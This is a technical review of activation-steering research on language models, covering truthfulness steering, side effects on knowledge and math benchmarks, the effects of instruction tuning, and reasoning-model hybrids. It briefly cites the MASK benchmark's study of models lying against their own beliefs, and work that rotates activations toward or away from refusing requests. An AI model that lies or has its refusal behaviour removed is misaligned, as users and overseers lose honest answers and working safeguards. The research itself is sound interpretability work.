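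Wang and colleagues report improvements of 142% for LLaMA and 19% for Llama 2 Chat, which exaggerates the decline from older to newer models. Both percentages are relative to the model's share of true answers without steering, and LLaMA's gain looks larger because its share was only 24%. On the true × informative score, the two models gained similar amounts, 19.2 and 16.9 points. The 34% reported for Llama 3 is the increase in true × informative, and the increase in true answers alone is 28%.

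The most recent comparison, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), tested several steering methods on four base models, with the same judges throughout. The paper's own method, COBRAS, changes the direction of the residual stream but not its length. It moves the stream in small steps toward nearby examples of true answers and away from false ones, so the steering differs from question to question. The table gives the steered score for three of the methods, with the gain in points and the share of headroom in brackets.

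| Base model | Unsteered, true × informative | Inference-time intervention | One contrastive vector | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 32.8% (+3.7, 5%) | 37.9% (+8.8, 12%) | 40.3% (+11.2, 16%) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 47.3% (+10.4, 16%) | 63.2% (+26.3, 42%) | 66.4% (+29.5, 47%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 53.6% (+10.6, 19%) | 61.0% (+18.0, 32%) | 68.1% (+25.1, 44%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 65.0% (+0.2, 1%) | 67.7% (+2.9, 8%) | 69.7% (+4.9, 14%) |

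The 2023 method gains about as much on Llama 3.1 as it did on the first LLaMA, and the single contrastive vector gains more, so this kind of steering can still work on newer models. However, the large gains reduce informativeness more than the 2023 result did. With COBRAS, the share of informative answers fell from 94.8% to 80.3% in Mistral and from 97.6% to 84.9% in Llama 3.1.

### Larger models

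*Representation Engineering* (2023) directly compares two model sizes in its steering experiments, which use the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA on the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The paper covers several ways of changing a model's activations. The simplest adds a fixed vector, built by running ordinary instructions through the model twice, once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one. The strongest runs each test question through the model under both requests and adds the difference between the two sets of activations. This takes more than three times the usual computation. Neither method learns from TruthfulQA questions, unlike inference-time intervention.

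| Llama 2 Chat | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Per-question vector | Best result from reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 34.1% (+3.1, 4%) | 47.9% (+16.9, 24%) | 58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 42.4% (+6.5, 10%) | 54.0% (+18.1, 28%) | 54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | – | – | 69.8% |

The 13B model gained at least as much as the 7B model under both methods. The 1.2-point difference under the per-question vector is well within noise for 817 questions, so the safest conclusion is that the gain did not shrink when the model nearly doubled in size.

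The 70B figure in the last column comes from scoring every answer choice along a direction in the activations that tracks truthfulness and taking the highest, without steering the model. It still matters for steering because it suggests how much the model's activations contain that its answers leave out. This gap is 28 points at 7B, 18 at 13B and 40 at 70B. If steering could close the gap at 70B, it would gain more there than in either smaller model. But reading an answer from the activations is easier than making the model write it, and the gap does not grow steadily with size.

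Wang and colleagues also report that their method scales to models of 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts what it believes, which separates lying from ignorance. Its researchers trained small additions to the weights of Llama 2 7B and 13B to move the models' activations along an honest-minus-dishonest vector. Both models became more honest but still lied in some cases.

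### Less headroom or less response?

Steering may produce a smaller gain on a stronger model only because that model has less room to improve. Li and colleagues list unsteered true × informative scores of 29%, 41%, 48% and 53% for LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. If steering always closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score, as it did in their 7B model, the gain would fall from 12 points at 7B to 8 points at 65B, even though steering closed the same share of the gap in both models.

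Larger models do not always have less room to improve, though. GPT-3 scored 21% with 0.76 billion parameters and 25% with 175 billion, and the unsteered 70B Llama 2 chat model did slightly worse on the multiple-choice test than the 7B one. In these families, limited room to improve would not explain a smaller gain from steering the larger model.

Headroom also doesn't explain the differences among the models Wang and colleagues tested. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had almost identical unsteered scores, but steering added 7.0 points to one and 10.5 to the other. Llama 2 Chat had less headroom than its base model but gained more than twice as much. Instruction tuning needs its own comparison, though, because it changes more than the starting score. ACT also complicates comparisons of headroom because, by design, it steers a model less when its activations already look truthful.

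Qwen 2.5 is the clearest case of a weaker response to steering. It had the highest starting score of the four models in the 2026 comparison, so a smaller gain was likely, but COBRAS also recovered a smaller share of its headroom, 14% compared with 44% in Llama 3.1 and 47% in Mistral.

COBRAS improved truthfulness less in Qwen than in Mistral, even when the ceiling is set below 100%. A ceiling of 100% may be too high because a truthfulness vector does little to make answers more informative, and only 86.4% of Qwen's unsteered answers were informative. With that as the ceiling, COBRAS achieved about 23% of the possible gain in Qwen and 51% in Mistral. The gap also remains in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of true to untrue answers), which have no upper limit. COBRAS raised the log-odds by 2.1 in Mistral, 1.8 in Llama 3.1 and only 0.3 in Qwen.

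The Qwen result has two other possible explanations. The first is that the steering was too weak. In their follow-up tests, Dalili and colleagues set COBRAS to move activations less far in Qwen than in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. But stronger steering might not have helped. Another method in the comparison raised Qwen's share of true answers from 78.3% to 82.9% but lowered its share of informative answers from 86.4% to 77.6%, so the combined score was lower than without steering.

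The second is that Qwen may have seen the test during training. Li and colleagues took LLaMA's poor unsteered score as a sign that TruthfulQA had not leaked into its training data. That argument doesn't apply to Qwen, which is newer and scores 78.3% true before steering. If Qwen had learned some of the answers in training, the questions it still missed could be the hardest to fix with steering.

Falcon's result is a reason not to read a trend into Qwen's. Falcon had the lowest unsteered score, and so the most headroom, yet COBRAS recovered only 16% of that headroom. Across these four models, the response to steering was weakest at the lowest and highest starting scores.

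A fixed vector may also be limited because no single direction suits every question. *TruthFlow* (2025) finds that in Llama 2 7B Chat, the direction from the representation of an incorrect answer to that of a correct one varies with the question. The evidence is a plot that compresses thousands of dimensions into two, but it is consistent with the larger gains from methods that adapt to the question, in Llama 2 at 7B and 13B and in all four of the newer base models.

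### MMLU and other knowledge tests

In at least one case, steering for truthfulness raised a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Li and colleagues took the directions and strength they had chosen on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to MMLU, and LLaMA-7B rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. The test set has about 14,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a 4.5-point gain. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger than on other datasets because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's. LLaMA-7B was also not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so steering may have improved how it picked among the options without bringing out much knowledge.

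On Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger base model, the same kind of transfer lowered the score. Dalili and colleagues fitted four methods on TruthfulQA and then measured accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, true × informative | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 61.6% | 48.7% |
| One contrastive vector | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.8% |
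| ODESteer (several small steps, each with a new direction) | 62.5% | 60.4% | 20.4% |
| SphericalSteer (rotation at constant length) | 63.5% | 45.5% | 1.0% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 48.5% | 1.3% |
| COBRAS with a gate | 64.8% | 61.6% | 48.6% |

The MMLU loss ranges from 1.2 to 16.1 points, depending on the method. The mathematics loss is far larger, probably because the model has to write out a chain of steps and steering disturbs every token of it, whereas an MMLU answer is a single choice. For example, adding the contrastive vector lowers the MMLU score by 1.8 points and the mathematics score by 33, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would miss the larger loss.

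The gate in the last row compares each new prompt with the TruthfulQA prompts and weakens steering when they differ. It restores both scores by nearly switching steering off. On Llama 3.1, at a slightly stricter setting than the one in the table, the researchers found that the gate left an average of 0% of the steering strength on MMLU prompts and 7% on GSM8K prompts. Both tests also lay out their prompts differently from TruthfulQA, so the gate may be responding partly to layout. The gate is a useful safeguard, but the restored scores do not show that a steered model keeps its knowledge.

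Questions that share TruthfulQA's layout are a harder test because the gate lets through more of the steering. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model has to prefer a correct answer to a plausible false one. With the gate at its loosest setting, COBRAS lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 67.1% to 60.3%. In 2023, the original method had raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on a version of the same test from 46.6% to 51.3%. The methods and steering strengths differ, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the model alone. Still, it suggests that the early gains on knowledge tests may not carry over to models that already answer most questions correctly.

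Steering can also fail to bring out facts that a model has. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, added a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to make it imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the results out of 100. The steered model averaged 51.4, but it scored 89.1 when simply instructed to play the same person, so it did have the facts. For personality traits, which need little factual knowledge, the two methods scored about the same.

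The MMLU losses and gains above come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether the damage depends on size. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) covers Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Vu and Nguyen rotated the models' activations toward or away from refusing requests and report very little loss of general ability. However, they measured that loss with 100-question versions of MMLU, TruthfulQA and four other benchmarks. For a model that scores about 60%, an ordinary 100-question sample has a standard error of about 5 points, which could easily hide a loss like the 1.8 points that the contrastive vector caused in Llama 3.1. Testing whether the damage depends on size would require the full MMLU, a mathematics test and several models from one family, with the steering strength in each set to give the same gain on the target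 behaviour.

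## What does instruction tuning change?

Instruction-tuned models usually respond more to the same steering method than the base models they came from. The size of the advantage depends on the model family and on how researchers measure it. On short word tasks in three families, steered tuned models scored 7 to 21 points higher than steered base models, but the tuned models also scored slightly higher without steering. When each model's unsteered score is subtracted, the tuned models' advantage is about 16 points for Llama, 6 for Mistral and 2 for Gemma. In the tool-choice experiments, tuned models were also easier to steer at most sizes, with the smallest advantage at 27B.

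Tuning could produce this advantage by improving the vector, if a tuned model represents the task more cleanly when the experimenter records its activations. Or it could improve the model's response to any vector the experimenter adds. An experimenter can tell these apart by adding a vector from one checkpoint to the other.

### Function vectors before and after tuning

Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors, which make a model carry out a task without examples in the prompt, worked better on average after post-training. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built contrastive function vectors for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The paper used 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, plurals and spelling a word backwards.

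Nadaf worded each task in eight ways, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". Each wording went through the same steps.

1. Run the model on 15 words, each after five worked examples, and average the residual stream at the last token.
2. Do the same for the 15 words without examples, and subtract this average from the first.
3. Add the difference at the last token of 50 prompts without examples, trying different layers and multipliers from 0.5 to 5.
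4. Count an answer as correct if the right word appears in the first few tokens, and keep the best score over all layers and multipliers.

The table averages the results over the 12 tasks.

| Model | Unsteered | With five examples | Steered | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.7% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 25.3 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 27.3% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 40.9 | 56% |
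| Gemma 2 9B, base | 32.2% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 34.8 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 39.4% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 36.4 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 19.4% | 38.8% | 43.9% | 24.5 | 30% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 20.6% | 36.2% | 51.3% | 30.7 | 39% |

Nadaf measures the effect of tuning as the difference between the steered scores of the base and tuned models, which is 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference includes any improvement in what the model can do without steering. On backwards spelling, for example, Gemma's steered score rose from 9% in the base model to 39% in the tuned one, but its unsteered score also rose, from 4% to 34%, so the vector added about 5 points in both.

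Steering worked better on the tuned version of Llama than on the base version, and greater ability at the task explains this only for some tasks. With five examples in the prompt, the base and tuned versions named the colour of an object about equally well (49% and 50%), but with steering they scored 36% and 72%. For capital cities, they scored 84% and 86% with examples, but 67% and 92% with steering. The base model had the knowledge, but its steering vector brought out less of it. In other tasks, the tuned model was better with examples too. Base Llama could rarely name the category that a thing belongs to, even after five examples (9%), and steering did no better. Tuned Llama scored 37% with examples and 41% with steering.

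All the steered scores are somewhat too high, because Nadaf chose the best layer and multiplier using the same prompts that produced the scores. This probably explains part of why steering beat five worked examples in five of the six models. It should affect the comparison between base and tuned versions less, since both went through the same search. The tuned versions also scored higher when Nadaf tested a vector from one style of wording on another. From base to tuned, the average score rose from 44% to 66% in Llama, from 64% to 74% in Gemma and from 42% to 48% in Mistral.

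Across the 12 tasks, unsteered accuracy correlates strongly with steered accuracy (r = 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it, because a vector that had no effect would give a correlation of 1. In base Llama, unsteered accuracy has a correlation of only about 0.36 with the gain from steering, and the task with the largest gain, capital cities, had an unsteered accuracy of 8%. The scores with five examples are better evidence for Nadaf's conclusion, since they show that the model could already name most of the capitals.

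### Which stage of tuning matters

Instruction tuning usually has several stages. In supervised tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request. Some developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo 2's developers released a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint after each stage, so experimenters can see which stages improve steering.

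Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, ran this comparison with function vectors taken from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and with the usual kind taken from examples. To build an instruction vector, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text, restored the usual output of one attention head at a time, and summed the average outputs of the 20 heads that most helped restore the right answer. They added the vector about a third of the way up the model and tested it on about 50 simple tasks, using prompts that contained only the question.

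Vectors taken from examples worked at all four OLMo 2 checkpoints. Vectors taken from instructions worked less well in the base model, but improved after supervised tuning and again after preference tuning. The final reinforcement-learning stage changed little. These results come from one model family, with a single run per setting, so the ranking of the stages may not hold elsewhere.

The attention heads may explain why the two kinds of vector differ. In the base Llama models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were several layers deeper than the heads for examples, but in the tuned models they were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues found no sign that tuning changed the heads for examples. They conclude that learning from examples is the more basic ability and that post-training adds a separate mechanism for working out a task from instructions.

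The choice of layer exaggerates one of these gaps. In base Llama 3.1 8B, instruction vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, but the main comparison added them at layer 11. Adding the vectors at each model's best layer raised scores but did not change the overall pattern.

### Do tuned models just answer in a form that scores well?

An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply directly, while a base model may repeat the question, invent another one or start writing a paragraph. If the score depends on one word appearing near the start of the output, the tuned model could score higher even if the steering vector had the same internal effect on both models.

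If that were the full explanation, tuned models should also score much higher before steering. In Nadaf's data, they scored 6 points higher in Llama, 7 in Gemma and 1 in Mistral. Answer form could therefore explain most of the 9-point difference between the steered scores in Gemma, about a quarter of the difference in Llama and a sixth in Mistral. On the bare questions that Davidson and colleagues used, tuning lowered the unsteered score from 13% to 8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 13% to 7% in Llama 2 7B.

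Another check is to show the base model the right answer form in the prompt. After five worked examples, the tuned Gemma and Mistral models scored 1 and 3 points lower than their base versions, and tuned Llama scored 8 points higher. The comparison is cleaner for OLMo 2. With written instructions, the base model scored 82% and the three tuned checkpoints scored 83% to 84%, so the base model understood the instructions and answered in an acceptable form. Yet vectors built from the same kind of instructions worked less well in the base model than in the tuned checkpoints. The check is less useful for Llama 2 7B, where the base model scored 58% with written instructions and the chat version scored 77%.

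Two earlier results also count against this explanation. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, task vectors worked no better after post-training, although a scoring advantage should have helped them as much as it helped function vectors. The tool-choice experiments fixed the start of the answer in advance, and tuned models still did better at most sizes.

Answer form therefore accounts for much of the tuned models' advantage in Gemma 2 and a smaller part in Llama and Mistral. A still untested possibility is that a vector may convey the task but not that the answer should be a single word, so a base model could start a longer sentence and run past the scoring window. Measuring the probability of the correct first token, as well as the written answer, would partly test this.

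### Moving vectors from tuned models to base models

Davidson and colleagues also added the instruction vector from each tuned model to the corresponding base model. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on bare questions rose substantially and came close to the tuned model's accuracy with the same vector. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the effect was minimal or slightly negative. The 3B base model had already responded well to its own instruction vectors, so the tuned model's vector had less room to improve accuracy.

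Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, found something similar for constraints on the form of an answer, such as lowercase text or valid JSON. They computed their steering vectors by contrasting the same request with and without the constraint. At each token, they scaled the push to bring the stream to the average level it had on prompts with the constraint.

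In the instruction-tuned models tested, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B, steering raised compliance with a constraint from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt did not mention it. Vectors from the tuned Gemma models also improved compliance in the base versions. At 2B, these vectors worked better than the base model's own, whether or not the prompt stated the constraint. A brevity vector from the tuned 9B model shortened the base model's answers more as steering strength increased.

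Transferring steering vectors between a base model and its instruction-tuned version helps separate the quality of the vector from the model's response to it. If the tuned model's vector steers the base model better than the base model's own vector does, the improvement must come from the vector. If the base model does nearly as well with the tuned model's vector as the tuned model does, the two models respond to it about equally well. Davidson and colleagues observed both results in three model families. For vectors taken from written instructions, tuning therefore seems to improve the vector more than the response. The base model can already act on a good task vector but does not produce a good one when it reads an instruction.

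One possible reason is that the heads that identify the task from an instruction are in later layers in a base model than in a tuned model. The base model's vector may therefore suit those later layers and work poorly a third of the way up.

This conclusion may not extend to Nadaf's vectors, which were derived from examples and never transferred between checkpoints. Vector length probably does not explain the difference there, because Llama's vectors were shorter after tuning (16.4 on average, against 20.5 before) and Nadaf searched for the best multiplier for each vector separately. Adding tuned Llama's vectors to base Llama would show whether the tuned model's 16-point advantage also comes from the vectors.

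### A direction for explaining by analogy

Xu (2026) asks in *From Geometry to Behavior* whether instruction tuning creates a direction in the activations or makes an existing one usable. Xu steered models to explain things by analogy, for instance by comparing a network handshake to knocking on a door. The steering vector is the average activation on requests such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" minus the average on requests for a technical explanation. Xu removed the vector's component in the direction of the word "Imagine", because strong steering otherwise made the model repeat that word endlessly.

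The study covers seven pairs of base and tuned models and groups them by whether the base model's pretraining included instruction data. The Gemma 2 developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, so a Gemma 2 base model has only learned to continue text. The Qwen 2.5 developers mixed it in, so a Qwen 2.5 base model has already been trained on answering requests. If exposure to instructions is what makes the analogy direction usable, steering should work on Qwen's base models but not on Gemma's.

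Another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy, its fluency and whether it addressed the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. Xu used 100 development prompts to choose the layers and 300 others to test the tuned models.

| Model | Base, steered (development) | Tuned, steered (development) | Tuned, unsteered (test) | Tuned, steered (test) |
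|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 3.04 | 3.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 3.18 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.97 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.02 | 3.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.98 | 3.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.98 | 3.28 |

Steering works in the tuned models. Random vectors of the same length had no effect in the tuned 9B Gemma model. Fifteen human raters gave steered answers an average of 3.16 for analogy quality, compared with 1.32 for unsteered answers and 3.80 for answers to prompts that asked for an analogy.

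Xu interprets the first two columns as a gradient. Base and tuned models differ by 2.0 to 2.5 points in Gemma, 0.8 in Llama and 0.1 to 0.7 in Qwen, which fits the idea that exposure to instructions makes the direction usable.

The Gemma gap mostly reflects whether the model answers questions at all. Gemma base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question under every condition. Even with perfect marks on the other two criteria, their overall score would be 3 / (1/1.2 + 1/5 + 1/5), or about 2.4, which is below the unsteered score of every tuned model in the table. At 9B, the steered base model trails the tuned one by 2.54 points, but the tuned model was already 1.86 points ahead without steering. Xu acknowledges that, in models that do not follow instructions, the study cannot fully separate a failure of the analogy direction from a general inability to answer.

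The Qwen base models avoid that problem because they can follow instructions. However, the near-tie at 14B is uncertain. The tuned model scored 3.14 on the development prompts and 3.78 on the test prompts, a difference far larger than the sampling error of at most 0.06. If the higher score is correct, the gap between the base and tuned models is about 0.7 points, similar to the gap in Llama.

Xu's second measure, the KL divergence, tracks how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, and it does not depend on whether the model answers the question. At 9B it reached 0.094 in the tuned Gemma model but never exceeded 0.018 in the base model, which suggests that the vector hardly reached the base model's output. But in the tuned 32B Qwen model it was only 0.004, and Xu takes this low value as a sign that the direction is already connected to the output. A low value cannot support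 both readings without a further test to tell them apart. Xu's discussion section also describes the divergence in Gemma base models as high, which contradicts the reported results. Steering strength is also not matched between base and tuned models. The multipliers apply to the raw difference, so a shorter vector in the base model would also produce a smaller shift.

The similarity in direction between base and tuned vectors does not explain the differences between base models either. The highest similarity over all pairs of layers is 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen, 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma and 0.30 in Llama. At the layer that worked best in the tuned model, Qwen's similarity falls to between 0.17 and 0.46, no higher than Gemma's 0.31 to 0.55. Llama has the least similar vectors, yet its base model scored higher than Gemma's. Xu also lists both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as pretrained without instruction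 data, so exposure to instructions cannot explain the difference between their base models.

The idea that instruction data in pretraining makes steering easier is still reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from one model family with such data and two without, and the families also differ in other ways. A better test would train the same model with and without instruction data in pretraining, steer both versions, and report each one's gain over its unsteered score.

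### Truthfulness and refusal

Post-training changes the steering directions for some behaviours more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models across several families and found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and that truthfulness vectors could be transferred between them. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model. Xu cites a 2025 study by Tilman Kerl in which refusal features found in a base model kept their geometry in the tuned model but no longer affected its behaviour.

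The difference makes sense given what post-training teaches. A base model is trained on many true and false statements and can learn to tell them apart from text alone. A chat model learns which requests to decline during post-training, so much of the refusal direction may form then.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering improved Llama 2 Chat's TruthfulQA results more than twice as much as the base model's. If tuning barely changes the truthfulness direction, a better vector probably doesn't explain the larger gain. The chat model may respond more strongly to a similar push, or more of its gain may come from evasive answers. By contrast, tuning seems to have helped instruction steering mainly by improving the vector. Adding the base model's truthfulness vector to the chat model, at the same strength relative to the residual stream, would show how much of the difference comes from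 how the chat model responds.

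## How much of the gain from reasoning training can steering reproduce in a base model?

In models of up to 8 billion parameters, learned steering vectors can reproduce most of the gain in mathematics that a base model would get from reinforcement learning (RL) on all its weights. At 32 billion parameters, the evidence comes from an experiment in which a finished reasoning-trained model directs the steering. Steering closed 49% to 94% of the gap between the base model and an RL-trained model, depending on the test, but only 12% to 32% of the gap between the base model and a distilled one. All these results depend heavily on how researchers prompt and score the unsteered base model, which often loses marks for how it formats its answers.

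### Letting a reasoning-trained model direct the steering

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine reasoning-trained models with their base models. Four are RL-trained models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B has had both kinds of training. To find out whether reasoning training teaches a model new kinds of reasoning step or only when to use the ones it has, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning-trained model determines when to steer it and towards which kind of step.

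1. Find the kinds of reasoning step. The researchers collected the reasoning-trained model's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each average from at most three entries in a short list of directions. Each direction comes to represent a common kind of sentence, such as carrying out a calculation or breaking a problem into parts. The final lists had 5 to 15 categories.
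2. Find where the two models differ. They ran the reasoning-trained model's solutions to 9,794 training questions through the base model and marked the tokens that the base model would not have chosen. The autoencoder assigned a category to each marked token.
3. Train one vector per category. With the base model frozen, they trained the vectors to make it choose the reasoning-trained model's token at the marked positions. They added the vectors about 37% of the way up the model, and a small network, trained at the same time, set the steering strength for each token.
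4. Run both models together on new problems. When the two models predict the same next token, the hybrid keeps it. When they differ, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning-trained model's activations, and the base model chooses its token with that category's vector added.

One test problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered 32B base model got it wrong. The steered hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17. Steering affected about 12% of its tokens.

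The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Each group of three scores is for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning-trained model, in that order.

| Reasoning-trained model | GSM8K scores (%) | Gain in points | Share of gap | MATH500 scores (%) | Gain in points | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 0.5B (RL) | 25.0 / 43.2 / 47.0 | 18.2 | 83% | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 8.9 | 95% |
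| ORZ 1.5B (RL) | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 16.2 | 71% | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 16.1 | 83% |
| ORZ 7B (RL) | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 19.2 | 88% | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 11.8 | 50% |
| ORZ 32B (RL) | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 26.0 | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 20.7 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | −0.5 | −3% | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | 1.6 | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | −1.6 | −3% | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | 0.8 | 1% |
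| R1-Distill 14B | 77.3 / 81.7 / 97.2 | 4.4 | 22% | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 6.1 | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 9.0 | 32% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 5.4 | 15% |
| QwQ 32B (both) | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 8.2 | 29% | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 5.4 | 14% |

### How recovery changes with size

For the RL-trained pairs on MATH500, steering adds more points in larger models but reproduces a smaller share of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The gain from steering rises from 8.9 points at 0.5B to 20.7 at 32B, with a dip at 7B. The gap between the base and RL-trained models grows faster, from 9.3 points to 34.7, so the share that steering closes falls from 95% to 60%.

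On GSM8K, the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers does not fall with model size. The gap stays between 22 and 28 points at every size, and the hybrid recovers 83% of it at 0.5B and 94% at 32B. The fall on MATH500 is therefore probably due more to hard problems than to size alone. The 0.5B reasoning-trained model solves only 37% of MATH500, presumably the easier part, so its hybrid can match it without solving many hard problems. At 32B, the hybrid must solve nearly all the hard problems to match the reasoning-trained model.

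The shares at 0.5B are also imprecise, because a two-point error in the hybrid's MATH500 score would change the share by about 21 percentage points at that size, compared with 6 at 32B. A third test, on 1,000 other problems from the same source as MATH500, supports the decline, with shares of 107%, 88%, 49% and 49% from the smallest model to the largest. Shares above 100% are possible partly because the reasoning-trained models sampled their answers at random, while the base models and hybrids always took the most likely token. On both sets of harder problems, most of the drop comes between 1.5B and 7B, and four models are too few to tell whether the share falls steadily or in a single step.

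In the distilled models, steering reproduces about none of the gain at 1.5B and 8B, and between 12% and 32% of it at 14B and 32B across the three tests. The researchers suggest that larger base models already have more of the reasoning steps that the distilled models learned from their teacher. But the 8B pair is the only one built on Llama, and the 1.5B pair starts from a version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for mathematics, which scores higher on MATH500 without steering than the ordinary 32B model does. Between 14B and 32B, the share of the gain reproduced rises on GSM8K and falls slightly on the other two tests. The evidence for a size trend among distilled models is therefore a single jump between 8B and 14B, which coincides with a change of model family.

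### Why distilled models recover less

At 32B, the RL-trained and distilled models share a base model and score similarly on MATH500, at 95.8% and 97.5%, but the hybrid gains 20.7 points with the RL-trained model and only 5.4 with the distilled one. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens steps the base model can already take, while a teacher's text may contain steps the base model cannot produce, even with an added vector.

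The researchers concede that the low recovery could instead reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. Their data on which vectors were used make this plausible. In the 14B distilled pair, two categories, restating the problem and short remarks about the reasoning process, account for nearly all the steered tokens on both tests, and calculation accounts for less than 1%. In the 32B RL-trained pair, calculation and problem decomposition are among the most common categories. A distilled model imitates its teacher's style as well as its reasoning, so many of its differences from the base model may be in wording. Steering at those points would do little for accuracy even if the base model had every skill it needed.

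The paper reports an average recovery of 76% for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. The 76% covers four ORZ models and three tests. The same calculation gives 8.5% for the four distilled models, or 10.7% if QwQ-32B is added. Leaving out both QwQ-32B and the third test also gives about 11%, so the published figure may include QwQ-32B or may cover only two tests. Either way, recovery is much higher for the RL-trained models, but the results behind the 11% average range from −8.5% to 32%.

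### Which parts of the hybrid matter

The researchers removed parts of the hybrid in the 1.5B and 32B RL-trained pairs and measured how much of the gap it still recovered, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. The full hybrid recovered about 77% in both pairs. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made both models worse than no steering, with recovery of −28% at 1.5B and −13% at 32B. Recovery was still slightly negative when they randomised both the vectors and the choice of category, leaving only the learned steering strength. Steering at random positions recovered −8% at 1.5B and 28% at 32B.

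Steering with the learned vectors at the right positions, but with a randomly chosen category, still recovered 20% to 28% of the gain. So part of the benefit doesn't depend on matching the vector to the step, and that part is about as large as everything the hybrids recovered for the larger distilled models.

Steering is applied to only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the RL-trained pairs, and the researchers argue that this is too little information to dictate correct answers. The percentage alone doesn't establish that, because 12% of a 400-token solution is 48 tokens, and choosing one of 15 categories at each could carry up to about 190 bits, far more than a short numerical answer needs. The categories are probably too coarse to encode answers this way, but the reasoning-trained model does give the hybrid information by identifying every token where the base model is about to write something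 different, including some where the base model is about to make a mistake.

The experiment provides limited evidence about elicitation because the hybrid needs the finished reasoning-trained model at every token. Anyone who could build the hybrid would therefore already have the better model. The hybrid's score shows what the base model can do when the reasoning-trained model supplies the timing, and a base model on its own has no source for that timing.

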